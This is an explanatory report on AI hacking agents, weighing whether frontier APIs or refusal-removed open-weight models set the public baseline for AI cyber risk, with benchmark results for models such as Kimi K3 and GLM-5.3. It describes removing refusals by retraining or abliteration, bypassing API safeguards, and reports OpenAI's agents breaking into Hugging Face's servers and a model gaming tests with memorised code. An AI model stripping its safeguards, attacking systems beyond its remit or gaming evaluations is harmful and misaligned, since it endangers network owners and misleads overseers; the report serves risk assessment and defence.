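# Hacking agents on open-weight models with refusals removed, and what sets the public baseline for AI cyber risk

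## What is being combined, and what a public baseline is for

A hacking agent combines a language model with a program that connects it to security tools. The model plans a step, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result. Security teams use these agents to find weaknesses in their own systems, researchers use them to measure what an attacker could do with a model, and attackers have begun to use them too.

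An open-weight model is one whose weights (the billions of numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. Most of these models are trained to refuse requests they classify as harmful, but removing the refusals has become fairly easy. An agent built on a model without refusals runs on its owner's hardware and seldom or never declines a request, and no company can monitor the traffic or ban the account.

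The strongest models, though, cannot be downloaded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer theirs through a frontier API, an interface that the developer controls and that lets people use the model without having a copy. Someone who wants help breaking into a network can therefore choose between a stronger model with safeguards and a weaker one without them. The public baseline is the most that a given kind of actor can achieve with models and tools already available to the public, and which of these two models sets it is in dispute. A student with a laptop and a criminal group with rented servers have different baselines, even when the same models and tools are available to both.

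### The agent cycle

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or contact another computer. The agent framework is the program around the model that provides tools, a memory of the steps so far, and a loop in which the model acts and sees the result.

Suppose a learner sets up a practice machine, a computer with nothing of value on it, and hides a short string of characters in one of its text files. The framework first sends the model the task of finding the string and a list of the available tools, here only a command line. The model replies with text proposing a command to list the files in the current folder. The framework extracts the command, runs it on the practice machine, adds the output of three file names to its record, and sends the whole record back to the model. Now that the record includes the file names, the model proposes opening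 the file called "notes". The framework opens it and returns the contents, which don't contain the string but include a remark that the older notes are in another folder. The model then proposes looking there, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its allowance of text.

Coding assistants use the same loop. A hacking agent differs only in the tools it is given and the machine it acts on. The loop also doesn't depend much on which model it uses. The framework only exchanges text with the model, so the framework's owner can usually switch between a frontier API and a downloaded model.

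The hidden string makes this example a very easy capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle that the player solves by finding such a string. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) lists cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) as typical CTF areas. A cyber range is larger, a simulated network in which the agent must complete a chain of attack steps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a range with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so even a full solution doesn't prove that an agent could do the same to a well-guarded company.

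Frameworks differ greatly in how much they add. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) lists some that do little more than pass actions and results back and forth, and others that add extensive tools, several models at once and human feedback. Budgets differ too. When several governments' AI safety institutes ran a joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they gave every agent a command line, the programming language Python and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), with ten attempts at each task. They then varied the set-up, for instance by removing a tool, to find out how much it mattered.

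This kind of effort to get a model to show its full capability in a test is called elicitation. The techniques in AISI's guide, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, include better prompts, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The guide cites research in which such techniques improved results about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The statement "this model cannot do X" is therefore incomplete. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, states that without an account of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about one test configuration.

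### What travels with a download

Companies train models to refuse certain requests. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), carried by WXXI News, describes large workforces that instruct models when and how to decline. This training changes the weights, so the tendency to refuse is in the weights and every copy has it.

The developer of a closed model also adds system-level safeguards: classifiers that block some requests and answers, monitoring that flags accounts whose requests form a suspicious pattern, identity checks that restrict who may use the more sensitive functions, and bans. These safeguards run on the developer's side of the interface and work because every request has to pass through it, so a person who downloads a model gets none of them.

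Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone who holds the model can trivially switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. AISI agrees in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), though it still sees some value in these filters against accidents and unsophisticated users. So of all the safeguards on a frontier API, only the trained refusal reliably comes with the download, and the new owner can change that too.

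There are broadly two ways to remove a model's refusals. The owner of a copy can train it further until it stops refusing, or can edit its weights without retraining, a method called abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"). Either method produces a refusal-removed model. Nobody can prevent the attempt, because the file sits on hardware the developer does not control and the work involves no request that a provider could turn down. A developer can try to build refusals that are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training will undo any of them, so the realistic aim is to make removal laborious.

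A developer cannot take back a model once it has published the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively sycophantic. OpenAI gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b when it published the model's weights that August. Casper and colleagues report that the model is downloaded over 3 million times a month. AISI's view is that a host can slow a file's spread by no longer offering it, but existing copies still work.

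Abliteration removes a model's refusals without teaching it anything, so a weak model stays weak. Whether the procedure also makes an agent less capable has to be measured. Because removing refusals adds no skill, some developers try filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that a compliant model has little of it to reveal. AISI and its research partners found this more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, but the best evidence comes from biology. For hacking, Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work at all, since the knowledge attackers need is so closely tied to what defenders need.

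The same overlap means that refusals also hinder honest users, so a person who runs a refusal-removed model may well be a defender. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Hugging Face's investigators tried advanced closed models, but the guardrails blocked their reverse engineering as a suspected attack. They turned to open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

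### How many refusal-removed models there are

In May 2026 NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Some months later, CBS News searched for "abliterated" and got more than 8,000 results. NPR attributes much of the growth to new tools that automate what used to be a job for a senior specialist.

These figures count uploads, and an upload may be a new model or a repackaged copy of one. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, separated the two in an inventory covering every method of removing refusals from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 12,360 entries on Hugging Face, but only 3,471 were original models. Another 8,164, about two thirds of the total, were compressed versions of those originals, on average 2.4 for each. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used a different method and found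 11,598 "uncensored" models on the same site a year before the 10a Labs inventory closed. The two totals count different things. If they measured the same quantity, growth would have nearly stopped during that year, just as every other indicator rose sharply. 10a Labs also relied on a single automated classifier with no human check, and did not measure how often the classifier erred.

The copies keep a model available after somebody deletes the original, but counting them tells us little about quality. About 41% of the entries that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits a laptop, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has around 120 billion. A public baseline is set by the most capable system that is publicly available, so one strong refusal-removed model in a capable agent framework would raise it, but a thousand more small models would not.

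The supply of uncensored models doesn't show how much people use them. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications that build on such models or recommend them, and 16% of those were cybersecurity tools. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, about when the models became simple to install. This was months before the sharpest rise in model uploads, so a shortage of models evidently wasn't what had held applications back. The inventory covers only what people published and doesn't show whether anyone used these applications in an attack.

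### Who needs a baseline

Evaluators need a public baseline to check their own work. If a government institute reports that a model fails at some kind of attack, and a month later an amateur with a better framework gets the same model to succeed, the institute's test understated what the model could do. This kind of underestimate occurred on InterCode-CTF, a collection of hacking puzzles. The published success rate for GPT-4o was at most 40% until another team spent five weeks improving the agent and reached 92% with the same model. Petrov and Volkov, who recount the episode, concluded that testers should invite the public to take part. In March 2025 they offered a prize pool of $7,500 to outside teams whose agents would compete against humans on 20 puzzles, and four of the seven agents solved 19. The models and puzzles are old now, but testers can underestimate a newer model in the same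 way.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has since turned this point into a commitment for the developers who sign it. It defines elicitation as technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can likely attain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also asks that the effort match the capabilities of potential misusers. If a model keeps refusing during a test, the test measures its refusals rather than its capabilities. Because the public can get open models that don't refuse, an evaluator who leaves refusals in place is testing with less capability than the public has.

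A developer about to publish a model's weights needs a baseline to estimate marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reasons that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare new models with what is already available.

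OpenAI did make this comparison before releasing gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could, then compared it with three open-weight models and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. They did not give the other open-weight models this training, which, as they acknowledge, understates what those models could do at worst. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. The comparison with o3 may have the opposite bias. They used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which had no refusals and was never public, as an upper bound on what an attacker might get from the public version by bypassing its safeguards. If attackers in practice got much less from the public version, the baseline was too high and the release looked more harmless than it was. The retrained gpt-oss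 performed below o3, and this result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Marginal risk assessments can mislead even when they use the right baseline, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increments which each look acceptable can add up to a substantial increase in total risk.

Defenders have less use for the subtraction. The people who run a hospital's network want to know what a likely attacker can do to them and when, regardless of which developer is responsible for the last increment. AISI notes that actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power, and that experiments can vary elicitation to match. Defenders can plan for the attackers they expect, who may not be the most capable. The timing depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI argues that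 while the most capable systems are closed, defenders with access to them have time to prepare before similar capabilities might become available without the safeguards. That time is as long as the lag only if the closed models' safeguards hold. If attackers can get past them, defenders have less time, and it may already have run out.

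## The case for each baseline

Some people think attackers already have something close to the best existing hacking models, because the companies that make those models sell access to them. Others think the baseline is whatever the best downloadable model can do with its refusals removed, because what a company sells under supervision isn't really public. People usually state only parts of these arguments, so the full versions below are reconstructions. Those who hold the premises haven't necessarily accepted the conclusions.

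### The argument for frontier APIs

1. The models that are best at hacking are closed.
2. The public can buy access to them.
3. Their safeguards stop some misuse, but not all of it.
4. When a difficult attack fails, the usual reason is that the model wasn't good enough, and not that it refused.
5. Therefore the public baseline is what a determined customer can get out of a frontier API, and a weaker model that never refuses adds little to it.

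The evidence that closed models are ahead is good. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it "significantly below" the newest closed models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is more favorable, reporting that the model sustained its performance over long tasks much better than earlier open models, but it still describes Kimi K3 as advancing along a path that closed models had already set.

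It is less clear that the public can buy the best model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for selected partners only, with no plan to make it generally available, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026). The premise is therefore true only of the best model on general sale. This may not weaken the argument much, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes its capabilities as comparable.

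Happe and colleagues also conclude from abuse reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that attackers can get past safeguards. But these reports describe customers the companies caught, so they are also evidence that monitoring works at least some of the time.

Kimi K3 is again the best support for the claim that capability matters more than willingness. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work, according to TechInformed, yet on 41 tasks involving flaws in a browser component it never managed to run code of its choice, which the strongest closed models did about half the time. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which customers can't do. The comparison therefore shows how capable the closed models are, but not how much of that capability customers can get. The whole argument depends on the word "imperfect", which could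 describe either a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts or one that fails every other time.

### The argument for unrestricted open models

1. A capability is fully public only if nobody can refuse it, watch people use it or take it back.
2. The developer of a frontier API can do all of these things.
3. A downloaded model is private and permanent, and its owner can modify it until it stops refusing.
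4. The best of these models are good enough for attacks worth worrying about.
5. Therefore the best open models, with their refusals removed, set the public baseline.

In June 2026, a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer. Riegler and colleagues report that access returned about three weeks later, after CAISI had tested the safeguards. Nobody could cut off access to Kimi K3 this way, because Moonshot has since published the model's weights.

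Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "controllable frontier" from a "lawless openly diffused frontier" in *Import AI 465*. He writes that most thinking about AI policy assumes a small number of companies with platforms where somebody can intervene, and that this assumption fails for models like Kimi K3. Clark does not conclude that open models set the baseline, since he also suspects that they generalise less well than their test results suggest. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that once the weights are open, the safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

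The remaining premise is that open models are good enough, and the best argument for it is in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers an attacker who wants money and doesn't care which victims it comes from. This attacker can profit even if nearly every attempt fails. Suppose an attempt costs $2 and has a 1 in 500 chance of bringing in $5,000. The average attempt then brings in $10. A model half as good brings in $5, which is still profitable, whereas a better model is of little use if its provider closes the account after the first few dozen attempts. These numbers are not from the paper and only illustrate its reasoning. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 for the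 closed models it compared them to.

This works only for weak targets. If a model has no chance at all against a well-defended network, a million cheap attempts don't help.

A bigger problem with the first premise is that an attacker who loses an account the day after breaking in has still broken in. Monitoring lowers the baseline only when it stops the attack or deters the attacker from trying. The open-model argument holds only if that happens often, which a strict definition of "fully public" can't establish.

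### Time to prepare

Open models lag behind closed ones, which AISI describes as giving defenders a head start. Defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses with the stronger closed models. AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months for the open models it tested in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Mozilla made good use of such a head start. Happe and colleagues cite its report on working with Mythos Preview, which records 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, against an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. But Mozilla had access to a restricted model, and an organisation without that access must wait for its suppliers' fixes and then install them.

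The head start depends on the closed models' safeguards, so the argument fits the open-model view better than the frontier-API view. Under the frontier-API view, the head start would end the day a closed model went on sale.

Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions give defenders time, but think they do so mainly against specific exploits in specific products. They point out that GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview within weeks, and conclude that this class of capability has already spread. But GPT-5.5 is closed too, and the spread of a capability from one guarded model to another doesn't help an attacker who needs an unguarded one.

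If AISI's lag applied to the models of April 2026, open equivalents would arrive between August and November. AISI warns against this extrapolation because open models may not repeat April's jumps. Developers can also deliberately limit hacking ability. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the weights to follow by 4 November, and said it aimed not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related data from the training material, and the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and the weaker version still beats its predecessor. If Moonshot is right, some of the remaining gap will result from a developer's choice,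 and other developers may choose differently.

### When it depends on the attacker

A third view is that there is no single baseline. Attackers differ in skill, money and need for secrecy, so a frontier API may set the baseline for some and an open model for others.

Skill is the difference that people write about most. Riegler and colleagues address the objection that restricting frontier models still limits the typical attacker, who can't build an effective agent framework around a weaker model. They accept this for the median attacker, but argue that policy is aimed at state-aligned groups and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that a framework becomes widely available once somebody publishes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes the many users who will lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards from the highly motivated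 actors who are the concern. The point about skill is weaker now that anyone can download thousands of ready-made models with refusals removed, although running a large one as part of a working agent still takes some skill.

Running a large open-weight model also takes money. Happe and colleagues think local hardware limits people to small models, which are typically weaker than closed ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter it takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop's memory. An attacker with money can rent the machines, but the hosting company then has a customer record, and the attacker loses some of the privacy that made the open model attractive.

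The need for secrecy can lead a more skilled attacker to use a weaker model. A beginner benefits most from a strong model that makes up for inexperience, and may not think much about the records left by using it. A spy agency has the staff to make a weaker model work and good reason not to send its plans to a foreign company, so it might rely on the weaker model despite having far greater means. Or it might use both.

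This view is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any result until somebody specifies which attackers fall on which side.

### The letter and the reply

The question reached Washington in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had startled the industry by approaching American performance at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration had considered action against open models. On 24 July, companies and other organisations published a letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories initially, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft's copy of the letter has more than 250 names.

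Most of the letter is about the economy. In the part on hacking, the signatories first concede that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers are using advanced AI, so defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

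The letter doesn't explain why defenders need open models in particular. A capable closed model would do unless it refused the work or became unavailable. Both had happened within the previous two months, when Anthropic's models were unavailable for three weeks and when closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in. The letter mentions neither event, although they are the best evidence for its case.

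Some evidence also suggests that open models can do a defender's work. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares 19 open and 7 closed models at writing detection rules, which security teams run over their systems' logs to spot intruders. When the agents were allowed to work longer, the best open models matched the best closed ones, one of them at a small fraction of the cost. This doesn't show that open models are also as good for attackers, because spotting an intrusion in a log is a different job from carrying one out.

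Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He denies that the company ever advocated a ban, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks open models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, for the reasons the letter concedes. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, because the people likely to misuse them are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, and admits that this would have to include China to be effective.

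Amodei rejects the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He also doesn't accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and the opposite seems to him at least as likely. His example is a virus that an attacker could make quickly while a defence took years. The example is reasonable for biology but applies less well to hacking, where a software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days. Happe and colleagues argue that attackers gain more from hacking tools in the short term, because defenders already struggle to install fixes and expel intruders, though defenders may catch up in the long run. Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply includes a measurement that would settle which side gains more.

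Both sides have money at stake. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Amodei answers that he never aimed to protect American AI companies from competition. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or services that open models need.

The programmer antirez objected to Amodei for a different reason. He considers open models the least of AI's risks and expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier lab, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He may be right, but a model that only its developer can use is not part of the public baseline.

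### Teaching agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues go further than the letter and argue that defenders have to build offensive agents themselves. For years, they say, the scarcity of skilled labour protected most organisations, because an attacker wouldn't spend weeks on a small target. Agents remove that protection because they can tailor attacks with little skilled labour. Safeguards inside the model won't stop this, because anyone who controls an open-weight model can undo them. Conventional defensive work such as vulnerability detection finds weaknesses but is poor at predicting how an attacker will use them, so defenders need to run agents against their own systems to find out before attackers do.

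They don't want everyone to have these agents. They propose that developers test each version, assign it a tier based on its skill, and run the dangerous ones only inside audited, isolated cyber ranges. Developers would use what the agents learned there to make patches and separate defensive agents, which they could release safely. This is nearly the opposite of the letter's proposal, though both start from the idea that defenders must keep up with attackers.

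Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that attackers may not adopt agents at all, since criminals need quiet, reliable tools. They think cheap automation spreads even when it works badly, as ready-made phishing kits did. In February 2026, they still doubted that agents would routinely find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Two months later, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands.

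The harder objection, which Zhuo and colleagues raise themselves, is that gated models can leak or be copied, and a stolen offensive agent would raise the public baseline by more than an ordinary release would. They propose isolation and tiered access in response, but nobody has yet tested how well these measures would protect such an agent. Their argument also doesn't favour either baseline, because the attacker they describe may use a frontier API or a local model.

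### Four points on which the views part

The disagreement comes down to four things that people can measure. The table gives what each view predicts.

| Disputed point | If frontier APIs set the baseline | If unrestricted open models set it | If it depends on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability gap | Open models fail at important attacks that closed models complete | Open models are close behind, or good enough for most targets | The gap decides attacks on strong targets and hardly matters for weak ones |
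| The effect of removing refusals | Few additional attacks succeed, because skill was the limit | Many more attacks succeed, and the model loses little skill | Beginners gain more than experts, who could already get past refusals |
| The gain from frameworks and training | Closed models gain at least as much, so they stay ahead | Open models gain more, because their owners can retrain them freely | Experts gain first, and others once somebody publishes the work |
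| The strength of API safeguards | Determined customers get most of the model's skill | Safeguards block or expose most serious attacks | Safeguards stop beginners much more often than experts |

Measuring the capability gap in months can mislead. A four-month lag means a larger gap if those months included a jump like April's than if little happened. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities.

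Removing refusals may matter less than the table suggests. AISI's testers found that refusals barely hindered them even with unaltered open models. If that's typical, abliteration makes little difference because the ordinary download is already nearly unrestricted, which doesn't count against the open-model view.

A good framework can greatly improve a weak model. In an experiment by Riegler and colleagues, a very small model found all nine flaws planted in a test program when it had hand-built components to help it, and triggered none of them without those components. But people can also put a framework around a closed model, so a large gain for open models doesn't show which baseline to use until someone tests closed models with the same help.

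CAISI judged Anthropic's API safeguards "extraordinarily strong" in June 2026, while Happe and colleagues find enough bypasses in the companies' own reports to call such protections beatable. Both can be right if most people who try to bypass the safeguards fail and a few succeed. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates the severity of bypasses from 0 to 4. A bypass scores zero if a publicly available tool can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time and without extra expertise. The release of a strong new open model would therefore lower the ratings of some Claude bypasses without any change to Claude's safeguards.

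## How far the best open models trail on hacking tasks

By September 2026, the best open model could write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) nearly as often as April's best closed model, but closed models had improved since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from 1 December, describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest cyber range to date.

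Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. Both models found a route in every run they finished, although AISI had not planted one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 on a test that AISI had expected no 2026 model to pass. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model only a few months older, failed every time.

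The network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) mentions that no human defenders were watching it, that some Windows protections were off, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. AISI has reported results only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how an open model would do. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, so an open model would probably have to be clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol to get in.

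### The newest tests of open models

The most recent government test of an open model appears to be CAISI's 17 September assessment of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, tested GLM-5.3 themselves and concluded that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview can. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close. A Swedish news report, Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, gives 50 working attacks in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

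Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so on this test Z.ai took about five months to catch up. That is roughly the lag AISI reported, although AISI had warned against using it to make predictions. Anthropic has a reason to present open models as dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory testing of capable models, but it has less reason to tell its customers that a free model nearly matches one it restricts.

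GLM-5.3 looks much weaker in longer attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 scenarios that each require a chain of dependent steps, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this is the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. Kimi K3 had become the first open model to complete one in August. The leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Realtid identifies these models as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and adds that the tests were not identical. The fractions therefore aren't strictly comparable, though the scenarios would have to be very different to explain a gap that wide.

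Irregular's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April on one kind of task, whereas Irregular's comparison is with models from September on whole operations.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of GLM-5.3's successes. In a test where models look for flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that remembers the original file can presumably spot what was changed, but that wouldn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original.

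Open models often do better in security companies' own tests. The Israeli firm A Security built web applications especially for its test, so no model could have memorised them, and planted 14 flaws in each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 12 flaws out of 14, so DeepSeek led by one flaw. The test included no Anthropic models. The models worked inside A Security's system of four agents and received the same 100 leads, so the test left out part of an attacker's work.

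The evaluation company Vals found a somewhat larger gap in November. It compared GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme, with a downloadable DeepSeek model on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report in Wired, says the OpenAI model completed 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%. In the harder scenario, where the models had to get through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21.

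Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for but could not revise, found that the model helps people find and exploit flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also ranked the model below both the best closed models and the best open models.

Perfect scores also need checking against the logs. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) describes a test by Tsarimi's company, Enclave, in which the model broke into all 11 vulnerable targets and none of the four repaired ones. Enclave then read the logs and found that six of the successes followed the planned route and five did not. Those five would be just as useful to an attacker, but they don't show the skill that Enclave designed the targets to measure, and may have been easier.

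### AISI's study of the lag

None of these tests measures the lag in months, because that requires running many models of different ages through the same tasks. AISI made such a comparison in July 2026. For each open model, it looked for a closed model with similar results, then counted the months between their release dates.

The larger part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. AISI sorted them by the experience they require. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for apprentices with one to three years in the field, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

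AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3 and the strongest open model at the time, did about as well on hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of difficulty. The overall result alone could have hidden a weakness on the harder tasks, because more than half the tasks were at the two easier levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

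The rest of the study used cyber ranges, mainly The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack starts after the intruder has gained a foothold, and the steps must be done in order, so a model that can't complete one step can't reach the later ones. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled.

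AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models, but understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro trails. On the cyber range, V4-Pro performed worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models of its time.

The method is also coarse, since AISI can only match an open model to existing closed models. After February's closed models, the next big jump came in April. If GLM-5.2 was slightly better than the February models but much worse than the April ones, AISI would still estimate its lag at four months.

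For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI's unpublished tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. An American assessment from the end of that year, by CAISI, is consistent with this. It found Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, weaker than Anthropic's Opus 4, a model about half a year older. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, the scores were 40.0% and 46.9%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench but lower on CVE-Bench.

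### Kimi K3 on the harder tests

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about a week before the joint British and American assessment came out. The model's hosting setup limited the institutes to a few tests, mainly The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University.

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It must turn the flaw into the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark has 16 markers of progress, starting with reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Later ones include reading and writing memory at will, and the highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. A model's score is the share of all markers it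 collects across the 41 flaws, so a model can score 32% without fully exploiting any of them, as Kimi K3 did.

The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the strongest closed models. The closed models' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
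| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

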